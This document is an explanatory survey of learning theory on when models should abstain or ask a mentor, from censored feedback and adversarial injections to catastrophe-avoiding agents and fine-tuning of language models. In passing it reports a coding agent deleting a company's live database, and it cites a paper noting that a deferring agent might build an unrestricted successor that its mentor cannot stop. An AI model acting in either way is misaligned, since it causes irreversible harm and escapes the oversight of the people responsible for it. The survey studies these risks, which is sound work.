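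In KWIK learning, the learner sees the truth after every abstention, but often a learner sees the truth only when it answers. For example, a voice assistant that replies "I do not understand" never finds out whether its best guess would have been right. Cortes and colleagues study this case, which later work calls censored feedback. The learner incurs a loss of 1 for a mistake and c for an abstention. In each round it follows one of K strategies, each of which combines a way of predicting with a rule for when to abstain. If it answers, it can work out the loss every strategy would have incurred, but if it abstains, it can do this only for the strategies that would also have abstained, whose loss is c.

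Against an adversary, the learner's expected excess loss over the best single strategy is at most

√(2(c² + 1) T log K)

after T rounds. With 2,000 strategies, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.2, this comes to about 398 points, or 0.04 per round. The algorithm picks strategies at random and gives extra weight to results that it had only a small chance of observing, which corrects for the missing ones.

A natural algorithm fails even when inputs are random, a setting that seems easier. Cortes and colleagues call this the bias problem, and an example with invented numbers shows how it arises. Half of an assistant's requests are typed and half are spoken, and each abstention adds a loss of 0.3. A cautious strategy abstains on every spoken request and gets 10% of typed ones wrong. A bold strategy always answers, and gets 30% of typed requests and no spoken ones wrong. The bold strategy has the lower average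 loss, 0.15 against 0.20.

Suppose the first few requests are typed. The learner sees that the cautious strategy does better and follows it. When a spoken request arrives, it abstains and learns nothing about how the bold strategy would have done. The bold strategy's record therefore contains only typed requests and stays at 0.30, so the learner never sees a reason to switch. After 10,000 requests, it has lost about 500 points to needless caution.

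Their remedy is the algorithm UCB-GT. It updates one strategy's record with rounds played by another only if the two have rarely differed on past inputs about when to abstain. The two strategies above differ on half of all requests, so UCB-GT would update the bold strategy's record only from rounds in which the learner tried it, whether the request was typed or spoken. In tests on ten datasets with 2,000 strategies, UCB-GT beat two simpler alternatives on every dataset. On most of them it did nearly as well as an unrealistic learner that sees the correct answer even after abstaining.

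### Ordinary inputs mixed with hostile ones

Most agents face a mixture of ordinary inputs and strange ones, some of which may be hostile. A theory that assumes random inputs fails on the strange ones, while one that assumes every input is adversarial requires far too much caution on the ordinary ones. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) proposed a model between the two in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. "Clean" inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may inject any number of other inputs, even a majority. The true rule belongs to the learner's hypothesis class and all labels are correct, so the adversary can choose inputs but not mislabel them.

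Mistakes count against the learner on every input, but abstentions count only on clean ones. Similarly, a doctor does nothing wrong by declining to diagnose a disease outside her field, but she shouldn't turn away routine cases.

The learner can count its wrong answers because it sees the correct ones, but it is never told which inputs were clean, so it cannot tell which of its abstentions counted as errors. After 500 abstentions, its logs look the same whether all of them were needless or none were. It therefore cannot tune its caution by watching its own abstention error. The bounds on that error are supported only by proof, and anyone who wants to check a deployed system needs separate tests for needless abstention.

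In this model, a learner that can abstain can solve some problems that a learner that must always answer cannot. For example, the cut-off for a safe dose might be any real number instead of one of 1,024 values. An adversary can then force unlimited mistakes from a learner that always answers, by repeatedly asking about doses in the gap between the highest dose known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe. A learner that abstains in the gap makes no mistakes. It is not penalized for abstaining on injected questions, which can only narrow the gap. The n-th clean dose falls in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier clean dose on its side, which has a probability of at most 2/n when the order is random. Over a million rounds, this adds up to an average of at most about 28 abstentions on clean doses.

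For slightly richer classes, a learner that answers only when certain abstains too often. Suppose a drug works within two separate ranges of doses, and clean inputs rarely fall in the second. Until the learner has found both ranges, an untested dose might lie in the undiscovered one, so the learner abstains on almost every new dose. Goel and colleagues suggest that the learner instead guess the label of the two nearest tested doses if they agree and abstain if they differ. Each wrong guess reveals a previously unknown range or gap, so the learner makes at most two mistakes.

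### A measure of remaining uncertainty

To extend this idea to other classes, a learner needs to measure how much it would learn from a mistake. A class shatters a set of inputs if its hypotheses can label them in every possible combination, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Cut-offs have d = 1, because no cut-off makes a higher dose safe and a lower one unsafe. Let ρₖ be the probability that the surviving hypotheses shatter k fresh clean inputs. Then ρ₁ is the probability that those hypotheses disagree about the next clean input.

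Goel and colleagues first assume that the learner knows the clean distribution and can calculate these probabilities. Their algorithm starts with k = d. For each input, it calculates what ρₖ would become under either label. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that leaves ρₖ larger, so a mistake cuts ρₖ by at least 40%. Once ρₖ is negligible, the algorithm moves down to k − 1. Over T rounds, it makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d clean inputs in expectation. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is roughly 1,400 mistakes and at most 60 abstentions. They conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow linearly with d, since the factor d² comes from starting a new count of mistakes at each level.

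Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved the conjecture by combining all the levels in one number, the weighted shattering potential:

Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d.

The designer chooses β, which makes larger shattered sets count for more. The learner computes what Θ would become under each label. It abstains if both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, and otherwise predicts the label with the larger value.

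The bound on mistakes takes one line. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ, never falls below 1, and shrinks to three quarters or less with every mistake. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

The learner abstains only when the two possible next values of Θ add up to more than 1.5 times the current value. Any excess over the current value comes from sets that the hypotheses shatter together with the new input. Adding the input to such a set gives it one more member and so β times as much weight in Θ. For a random clean input, the excess therefore averages at most Θ/β. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds Θ/2 with probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs over T rounds is at most 2T/β.

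For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the limits are:

| β | Mistakes | Expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 640 | 0.02 |

The limit on mistakes holds in every run, no matter how many inputs the adversary injects or whether it reacts to the learner. Cutting needless abstentions on clean inputs from 2,000 to two adds at most 240 mistakes.

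For real-valued cut-offs, Θ is 1 plus β times the chance that a clean dose lands in the gap. When β is a million, the learner guesses inside the gap until that chance falls below one in a million, making at most 48 mistakes before then. A learner that predicts only when certain makes no mistakes and abstains on about 28 clean doses, so it has the better guarantee for most uses. The potential is useful for classes like the one with two dose ranges, where predicting only when certain means abstaining almost all the time.

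### The price of not knowing what is normal

These results make the strong assumption that the learner knows the exact distribution of clean inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that naively estimating the required quantities from samples would take a number of samples exponential in d. They also prove that a learner that doesn't know the distribution must do far worse, even when d = 1.

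The construction resembles a maze with 1,000 doors at every junction and one hidden route. In each round, the learner sees a door and must say whether it is on the route. A run of a million rounds has 1,000 stages of 1,000 rounds each. Each stage shows doors picked at random from the next junction on the route. The inputs in one randomly chosen stage are clean and the adversary injects all the others, but the learner can't tell which stage is clean.

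If the learner says "no" until the right door appears, it makes one mistake in each stage where that door appears, which happens in about 632 stages. If it always abstains, it is penalised only for the 1,000 abstentions in the clean stage. Mixing the two approaches still leaves a total penalty of at least the order of √T, because every uncertain question adds roughly one thousandth of a point whether the learner answers or abstains. A learner that knew the clean distribution would recognise the clean stage, answer there and abstain without penalty everywhere else, making at most one mistake.

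Upper bounds took three years to reach this limit. Goel and colleagues came within a logarithmic factor of √T in 2023, but only for classes with d = 1 and for rectangular boxes. Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its injected inputs in advance. Since the learner cannot tell which rounds are clean, their algorithm creates a separate weak learner for every small set of rounds, and each one assumes its own set is clean. One of these assumptions must be right, and a voting procedure makes the group perform almost as well as the learner that made it. The algorithm is impossible to run as described, because there are more than 10⁵³ ways to choose even ten rounds from a million.

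| Result | Classes covered | Growth when mistakes and abstentions balance | For T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | d = 1, boxes | √T | 1,000 |
| Yu and Blanchard | All with finite d | T^(3/4) | 31,623 |
| Edelman and Goel | Straight-line divisions of a plane | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | All with finite d | √T | 1,000 |

The last column ignores constants, logarithms and the dependence on d.

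Blanchard and colleagues (2026) closed the gap by applying their potential to the learner's own history. They use a weighted count of the sets of past inputs whose labels could all have been different without contradicting any other label. They weight the count because an adversary could manipulate the more obvious estimate of ρₖ, the fraction of such sets. Repeating one input many times would push the fraction towards zero, since the copies determine each other's labels, but it would not shrink the weighted count in this way or teach the learner anything new.

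The count can grow by a factor of at most 1 + β per round, and β is now small, so mistakes can recur only at a rate proportional to β. Any history contains only about 2d/β inputs on which the learner would have abstained had they come last. Because clean inputs arrive in random order, the learner abstains on the i-th clean input with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Giving older inputs more weight removes a remaining logarithmic factor.

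For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, the learner can limit mistakes to the order of T^α and expected clean abstentions to the order of d × T^(1−α). A generalised version of the maze shows that no learner can beat this tradeoff for every class of dimension d. Balancing the two kinds of error gives a total on the order of √(dT).

"Tight" here describes how the errors grow; the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With d = 10, a million rounds and the balanced setting of β, the explicit upper bound allows about 21,500 mistakes, or about 2% of all rounds. The general lower bound, with its stated constant of 1/1,024, rules out only totals below about three. The theorem is therefore a good guide to how errors scale, with a run 100 times longer having about ten times as many, but a poor guide to how many errors a particular run will contain.

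### Hidden labels and adversaries that react

The learner that is given the clean distribution uses labels only after mistakes, so it loses nothing if the true label is hidden when it abstains. Without that distribution, censored feedback causes the same problem as in the voice assistant example. If a learner builds its history only from the labels it receives, that history depends on which inputs it chose to answer, and the argument from random order no longer applies. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this by storing every input without its label, using labels only to correct mistakes, and periodically restoring the full hypothesis class. The guarantee stays the same up to constant factors and a small additional term. Censoring therefore does little harm in this model, provided the learner does not treat the cases it answered as representative.

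An adversary that reacts to the learner is harder to handle. If later injections depend on earlier clean inputs, reordering the clean inputs would change the injections, so the argument from random order fails again. For linear rules with p input variables, Blanchard and colleagues still prove a bound on the order of T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T mistakes. For p = 2 and a million rounds, the second term alone is about 16 million before constants, more than the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative until runs are much longer. It is not known whether any learner can handle reactive adversaries for every class of finite VC dimension.

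Running time is another obstacle. Computing the potential typically takes time exponential in d, so the learners with the most widely applicable of these guarantees are still too slow to run on large problems.

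## Guarantees when a single mistake cannot be undone

A learner that makes 240 mistakes in a million rounds does well by the standards of the previous section, because every mistake is equally bad and none affects later rounds. But even one mistake can be unacceptable, as it was when the coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database.

Learning theory usually measures an agent by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what some reference policy would have earned. An algorithm succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. With a regret of √T, an agent loses 1,000 points over a million rounds, or a thousandth of a point per round. The agent can make serious mistakes early and still succeed, but only if enough good rounds remain available afterwards to bring the average down.

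*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example in which no algorithm can guarantee a good result. In state 1, action a earns the agent 1 point and keeps it there, while action b moves it to state 2, where it earns nothing forever. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in until it tries an action. If it tries a first with probability p, it loses almost everything with probability 1 − p in the first environment and with probability p in the second. In at least one of them, it expects to lose about half or more of what it could have earned.

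Theorists usually assume such traps away. Some assume that the environment contains none, and others that someone resets the agent after each episode. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent with the reference policy only from the state the agent has already reached. By this measure, an agent in a trap makes no mistakes, because no other action would do better there. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter, so they are unsuitable for controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery.

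To avoid traps, an agent needs information from a source other than trial and error. One such source is a mentor, a supervisor whom the agent can ask what to do on the current input.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how much a mentor helps when the only goal is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. In each round the agent sees an input x and either chooses an action y itself or queries the mentor, whose fixed policy πᵐ then supplies the action. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe on input x, given that none has happened so far. The agent has to survive every round, so its chance of surviving the whole run is the product of its payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

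R = ∏ μ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ μ(xₜ, yₜ).

Because the payoffs multiply, tiny risks matter. An agent that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk every round has an average payoff of 0.9999, but its chance of surviving a million rounds is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, effectively zero. To keep the total risk over those million rounds below 1%, its average risk per round must be below about 1 in 100 million. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as T grows. They also want the number of queries to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent gradually learns to act without help.

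The total risk can be smaller for longer runs because the agent knows T in advance and uses stricter settings when T is larger. Within a single run, the risk still only accumulates.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions and is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as the mentor, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

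### Applying advice to similar inputs

The mentor's answers are useful only if the agent can apply them to inputs it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety when the agent faces x but does what the mentor would have done on x′. The right side is L times the distance between the two inputs. Suppose x is an X-ray with a 3.1 mm spot, x′ is one with a 3 mm spot, and L is 0.01 per millimetre. If the agent treats the first patient as the mentor would treat the second, the risk rises by at most 0.001.

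If the danger jumps sharply at 3 mm, the assumption fails for this way of measuring distance, and the agent needs a representation that puts the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to know L or the representation, but it must be able to find out how far the current input is from the nearest relevant one. Even that is demanding, because the commands for deleting a test database and a live one can be almost identical, so a measure based on their text would place the two situations close together. The inequality would then hold only for a huge L, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to L.

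Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's policy were fatal, the agent would have to match the mentor at every step. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a limited number of queries cannot do this, even under the conditions that make ordinary learning easy.

### Why local generalization is not enough

Even with local generalization, any agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. In that case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

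The proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and two possible actions. It divides the interval into equal sections, each with its own safe action. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section, and its risk rises towards the middle as steeply as L allows. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so an answer from the mentor in one section gives no information about any other.

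As an invented example, suppose T is 1,000,000, L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent makes 1,000 queries. A wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 0.00005, and 0.000025 on average. The queries cover at most 1,000 sections. About 900,000 inputs fall in the other 9,000, where the agent can only guess, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 of them. Although each risk is small, together they add up to 11.25, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

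The number of sections must be between the number of queries and T. With a million sections, each would be so narrow that an agent that was wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of surviving. The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and sees all the inputs in advance, because the mentor's policy can still change arbitrarily from section to section.

### Asking when the nearest precedent is too far away

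To exclude such arbitrary policies, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows. The class must have finite VC dimension if the inputs are random and not too concentrated in one place, or finite Littlestone dimension if an adversary chooses them. Their algorithm then works as follows in each round:

1. With a fixed probability, the agent queries the mentor regardless of the input. It then lowers the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently.
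2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate policy at random, favouring those with higher weights, and notes the action that this policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored input on which the mentor took the same action. If that input is further away than a set threshold, the agent queries the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

The precedent in step 3 has to involve the same action. If a driving agent proposes to continue through a junction, a very similar junction where the mentor braked gives it no reason to think that continuing is safe.

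The weighting scheme is a standard method called Hedge, and it limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. Local generalization limits the damage each time this happens to L times the threshold. Multiplying the two limits gives the bound on regret. For inputs with n dimensions, and leaving out constants, logarithms and factors such as L and the dimension of the policy class,

regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and queries ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

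For T = 1,000,000 this gives:

| n | Mistakes | Risk per mistake | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

When situations are described in one dimension, the agent asks in a tenth of all rounds and is at most about one percentage point more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. With ten dimensions, it asks in 72% of rounds, and the upper bound on the gap is 52 points. Lowering that bound to one point would take 10⁴² rounds, because the agent needs a precedent in each small region it visits, and the number of regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Descriptions of real situations usually have far more than ten dimensions.

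Restoring the omitted factors, the class dimension and the logarithm, raises the 0.01 in the first row to about 1.4 if the policy class has dimension 10 and L is 1. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so at a million rounds the bound guarantees nothing even for n = 1. The theorem shows that a safe agent can eventually become self-sufficient, but a developer cannot use it to determine when to trust one.

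Most of the queries do not signal ignorance. For n = 1, about 100,000 queries come from the random checks in step 1 and about 10,000 from unfamiliar inputs. A mentor who receives a query therefore cannot infer that the agent is having difficulty unless the agent also reports which step produced the query.

### Earning rewards as well as surviving

A surgical robot can avoid catastrophe by never operating, but then it is useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the approach to Markov decision processes, in which the agent's action affects the next state and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's on separate runs from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches a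 state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the agent falls into one that gives 0 forever, the agent's regret is almost T.

The proof builds the final algorithm in three reductions:

- An ordinary learner sees the correct action after every round. To save queries, the agent asks at random in k of the T rounds, on average, and trains the learner on those rounds alone. This multiplies the bound on mistakes for k rounds by T/k.
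- The agent follows this learner where it has a close enough precedent and asks the mentor elsewhere. As before, this limits the harm from each mistake.
- The same algorithm, without any change, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on total harm from the second reduction.

The last reduction is the least obvious. Suppose the agent's departures from the mentor's policy shift the probabilities of the next state by a total of 0.01 over the whole run. At any step, the distribution of states the agent might be in differs from the mentor's by at most 0.01, so the agent loses at most about 0.01 points per step, or 10,000 points in a million steps. If the total shift approaches zero as T grows, the loss per step does too.

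Regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, that is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10, so in ten dimensions the agent may lose half the available reward and query the mentor on half the steps. When avoiding catastrophe is the only goal, the new proof gives a regret of about 0.03 with 32,000 queries for n = 1, compared with 0.01 with 100,000 queries in the earlier version.

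This is apparently the first result of its kind for infinitely many states, where an agent may never see the same state twice. It relies on several strong assumptions. Local generalization must hold for the probabilities of the next state, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class, and the agent must observe the state fully and measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare perfect distance measurement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Whether a language model could measure unfamiliarity well enough is a separate question. They suggest that starting with recorded examples from the mentor could greatly reduce the number of queries.

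### Bayesian agents that defer

An agent can also recognise danger without measuring distances, by keeping a set of hypotheses about the world and asking for help when some of them predict trouble. Kosoy's agent does this with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. It samples one hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the mentor would never take that action, and if so, it lets the mentor act instead. The rule resembles the enumeration algorithm in KWIK learning, which abstains when the remaining hypotheses give different predictions.

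The mentor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent can therefore learn to outperform a safe but mediocre mentor, which Plaut and colleagues do not guarantee. For a planning horizon of a million steps, and ignoring all other factors, Kosoy's bounds limit regret to about 32,000 and requests for help to only about 32. But both bounds also grow as the 3/2 power of the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses they are 1,000 times larger, and the bound on regret exceeds the most the agent could earn.

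In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) allow infinitely many hypotheses. Their agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among these models. It defers to the mentor when that worst case has zero value, or when the mentor would do much better according to a randomly drawn pair of models.

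The safety proof applies to any event E that has never happened, such as the deletion of a live database. One of the agent's hypotheses matches the true world exactly until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No past observation can count against this hypothesis, because it has matched the true world so far. If β is high enough, the hypothesis stays in the agent's set, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers, even if its designers never described or thought of E.

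The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the initial probability of the true world-model and c is the relative initial weight of the hypothesis about E. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, lowering this bound to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking, but they give no bound on how long this takes.

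Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reach a similar result with a simpler agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as a large negative number, −M. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If it otherwise expects the full reward of 1, this happens when it assigns a probability of at least 2/(M + 1) to receiving −M forever. For M = 999, that is 1 in 500. It also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn from what its mentors do. Over T steps, the number of steps on which it does worse than its best mentor grows slightly faster than T^(2/3), which is roughly 10,000 in a million if we ignore constants.

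For a large enough M, the agent is never the first to trigger a given event, but each additional bit needed to describe the event doubles the M required. The guarantee also covers beneficial events, so the agent will not achieve a result that requires abilities no mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that the agent might build a successor without the same restriction, and a mentor who takes over may be unable to stop it.

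None of these Bayesian agents is practical for complex tasks. Kosoy's agent needs a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth, Cohen and Hutter's is tractable only for very simple classes of models, and no computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly.

### Abstaining with nobody to ask

As companies deploy more agents, they may not be able to supervise each one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. In each round, the agent either abstains and earns 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on one familiar input, and the distance from that input measures how unfamiliar a new one is. The reward for committing can fall as this distance grows, but by at most L per unit of distance.

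Abstaining also teaches the agent nothing. The voice assistant in the previous section had the same problem, but its mistakes had a limited cost.

Liaw and Plaut first show that caution is necessary. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, and the inputs come from a distribution whose average distance is infinite, such as the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values unusually often. An agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret. Most runs would turn out fine, but the rare disasters are large enough to make the average infinite. Many standard algorithms start this way, by trying every action once.

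They then show that caution cannot always succeed. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T from the familiar one. In one world, committing always earns 1, and in another it earns 1 − L × distance. With L = 1 and T = 1,000,000, an agent that never commits gives up 1,000,000 points in the first world, while one that commits even once loses 999,999 points in the second. The agent can only find out which world it is in by committing, so no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T.

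Between these extremes, a cautious algorithm works. It sets a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar input and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one, even when unsure of the outcome, until the results there show that this is harmful. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 the agent never risks much more than 14 points at a time. The algorithm suits settings where moderate losses are acceptable but extreme ones are not.

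When the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most on the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T).

The first term covers the reward lost while learning inside the region, and the second covers the reward lost by abstaining outside it. When inputs follow a standard Cauchy distribution, about 4.6% fall outside the region at T = 1,000,000. If committing would have earned 1 point on each of them, the agent misses about 46,000 points. It cannot discover this, because it never commits there. The first term has the same weakness in high dimensions as the bounds for agents with mentors, and when its logarithms are included, it exceeds a million at T = 1,000,000 even for n = 1.

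In simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds, the algorithm did much better than this bound suggests. Liaw and Plaut tested Gaussian and Cauchy inputs, each with two reward rules. Under one rule, committing always earns a reward of 1, and under the other it earns 1 − distance. The cautious algorithm did well in all four cases. A standard algorithm that ignores unfamiliarity did well in three, but performed terribly with Cauchy inputs and the 1 − distance rule, where inputs were often extreme and committing on them earned very low rewards. The simulations are small and synthetic, and test the algorithm only where its assumptions hold.

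These guarantees apply only if abstaining is safe. A robot can decline to begin an operation, but stopping halfway through may be the most dangerous thing it could do. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable, because an agent can make up any fixed number of lost points over a long enough run. The trap in Kosoy's example is worse, because an agent that enters it can never earn anything again.

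## What the proofs imply for fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning adjusts a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, either by training it on example replies or by rewarding some of its own replies. Most of the learners in the last three sections instead keep an explicit set of hypotheses, and their guarantees depend on what that set contains. AI alignment researchers saw the appeal of such guarantees, and most of the obstacles to using them, well before chatbots became common.

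### Proposals to build alignment on KWIK learning

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) list "inductive ambiguity identification" first among the eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The aim is a system that detects when its training data do not settle a question and then asks a person. They illustrate this with a parable about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would output ⊥ at the first American tank in sunshine, and a person's label would then rule out the wrong hypothesis. The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier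 identified bugs by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a page from an online reference work on alignment, applies the idea to predicting how people would answer questions. The hypotheses are 100 experts, at least one of which is good, and the learner asks a person when experts with a good record disagree by more than ε. According to the page, such guarantees are hard to prove for anything richer than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

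Taylor and colleagues named the same obstacle, and a second one, that some hypothesis in the set must be correct. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why this is unrealistic. The actual universe will not be among the hypotheses, since these "need to fit in your head". The talk suggests a weaker condition, a "grain of truth". Let P(f) be the probability that an ideal prior would give to a rule f, and Q(f) the probability that the system's own prior gives it. The condition is

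Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.

With k = 1,000, a rule that deserves a probability of 50% must get at least 0.05%. The system can badly underrate the true rule but must not exclude it. MIRI had only initial results for this approach. Cohen and Hutter's Bayesian agents rely on a similar condition.

Human feedback is also scarce. Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* considers a system that answers 100,000 questions a day when a person has time to answer only one, and a single unacceptable prediction makes the day a failure. Checking a question at random is nearly useless because, as *Active learning for opaque predictors* points out, a bad hypothesis might differ from the good one in only a few strategically chosen situations. If it differed on one question a day, random checks would take about 274 years on average to find a case. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of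 good and bad predictors* describes a proposal to ask people the questions on which the predictors disagree. This is close to what a KWIK learner does, but it requires a way to find the disagreements.

### Do the assumptions hold?

| Assumption | Guarantees that need it | Does it hold in fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| A known class contains the true rule | KWIK, mistake budgets, injected inputs, agents with mentors | Not for open-ended questions |
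| The learner can compute which hypotheses survive | KWIK, mistake budgets, injected inputs | Not for large networks |
| The learner sees the answer after abstaining | KWIK, mistake budgets | The trainer has it, but the reward usually hides it |
| Distance shows how far advice carries over | Agents with mentors, cautious agents without them | No known measure for text meets the requirement |
| Learning continues in use | All of them | Usually not |

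A language model's hypotheses are the possible settings of its parameters, and no setting gives the right answer to every question a user might ask. A million people's birthdays give no clue to the next person's, so a class that covers birthdays has to include every way of assigning dates to people. A KWIK learner for this class would abstain once for each person and then only repeat birthdays it had been told. The assumption that the class contains an accurate rule is more plausible for a narrower target, such as whether this particular model's answer will be correct, but it is still an assumption.

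The second assumption fails because fine-tuning produces one setting of the parameters. A vast number of other settings would fit the training data about as well, and nobody can list them to check whether their predictions agree. Taylor and colleagues left open what guarantees might be possible for a class as complex as neural networks. One substitute is to train several models and compare their answers. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) note that this takes a great deal of computation for language models and has no theoretical justification as a measure of uncertainty. Sampling several answers from one model takes less computation, but all the samples come from the same hypothesis, so when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, the samples agree on it.

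During fine-tuning, the trainer often has an answer key. But as with the voice assistant, when the model abstains, a ternary reward doesn't show whether its best guess would have been right. GRPO partly solves this by comparing several samples for the same question, but that doesn't help if every sample abstains. After release, the correct answer is available only if a user supplies it.

Language models represent text as lists of numbers, often thousands of them, so distances between texts are easy to compute. The guarantees, however, require distances that satisfy local generalization. A distance based on wording does not, because it places the command that deletes a test database close to the one that deletes a live database. Even a perfect measure would not help much in so many dimensions. Under the formula for Plaut and colleagues' first algorithm, an agent working in 1,000 dimensions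 would query its mentor in more than 99% of a million rounds.

Finally, KWIK's limit on abstentions covers the learner's whole life and is finite because the learner improves after abstaining. Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters before release. Unless something else supplies the missing information, a frozen model will keep abstaining on the same questions and repeating the same errors. Its total number of abstentions has no limit, so only the rate matters. That rate can change because people react to the system. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn of the classifier, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters.

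### Which results still apply

Without these assumptions, a developer cannot rely on KWIK's accuracy, the mistake budgets or the safety of agents with mentors. The impossibility results are more robust, because a learner with less help cannot have a better worst case. In the example of the safe, even a learner that knows the class and sees every answer may need more than a million abstentions to avoid one mistake. Users' questions may be much easier than the worst case, so this figure is not a forecast. But a developer who insists on zero errors for open-ended questions should expect a model that rarely answers. Allowing even a few errors can remove most of the abstentions, which is a good reason to train with a moderate error penalty instead of an enormous one.

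A language model that learns only from feedback on the questions it answered can get stuck being too cautious, and its log of abstentions does not show which ones were unnecessary.

The bound of Cortes and colleagues is one positive guarantee that still applies, though it only compares the learner with the best of K fixed strategies. It requires neither a true hypothesis nor feedback after abstentions. A developer could freeze a language model, treat 100 different confidence thresholds as the strategies and let the algorithm choose among them during use. However, the algorithm would need to receive the correct answer every time the system answered, which rarely happens with a chatbot. Matching the best threshold would also help little if the model's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

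### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

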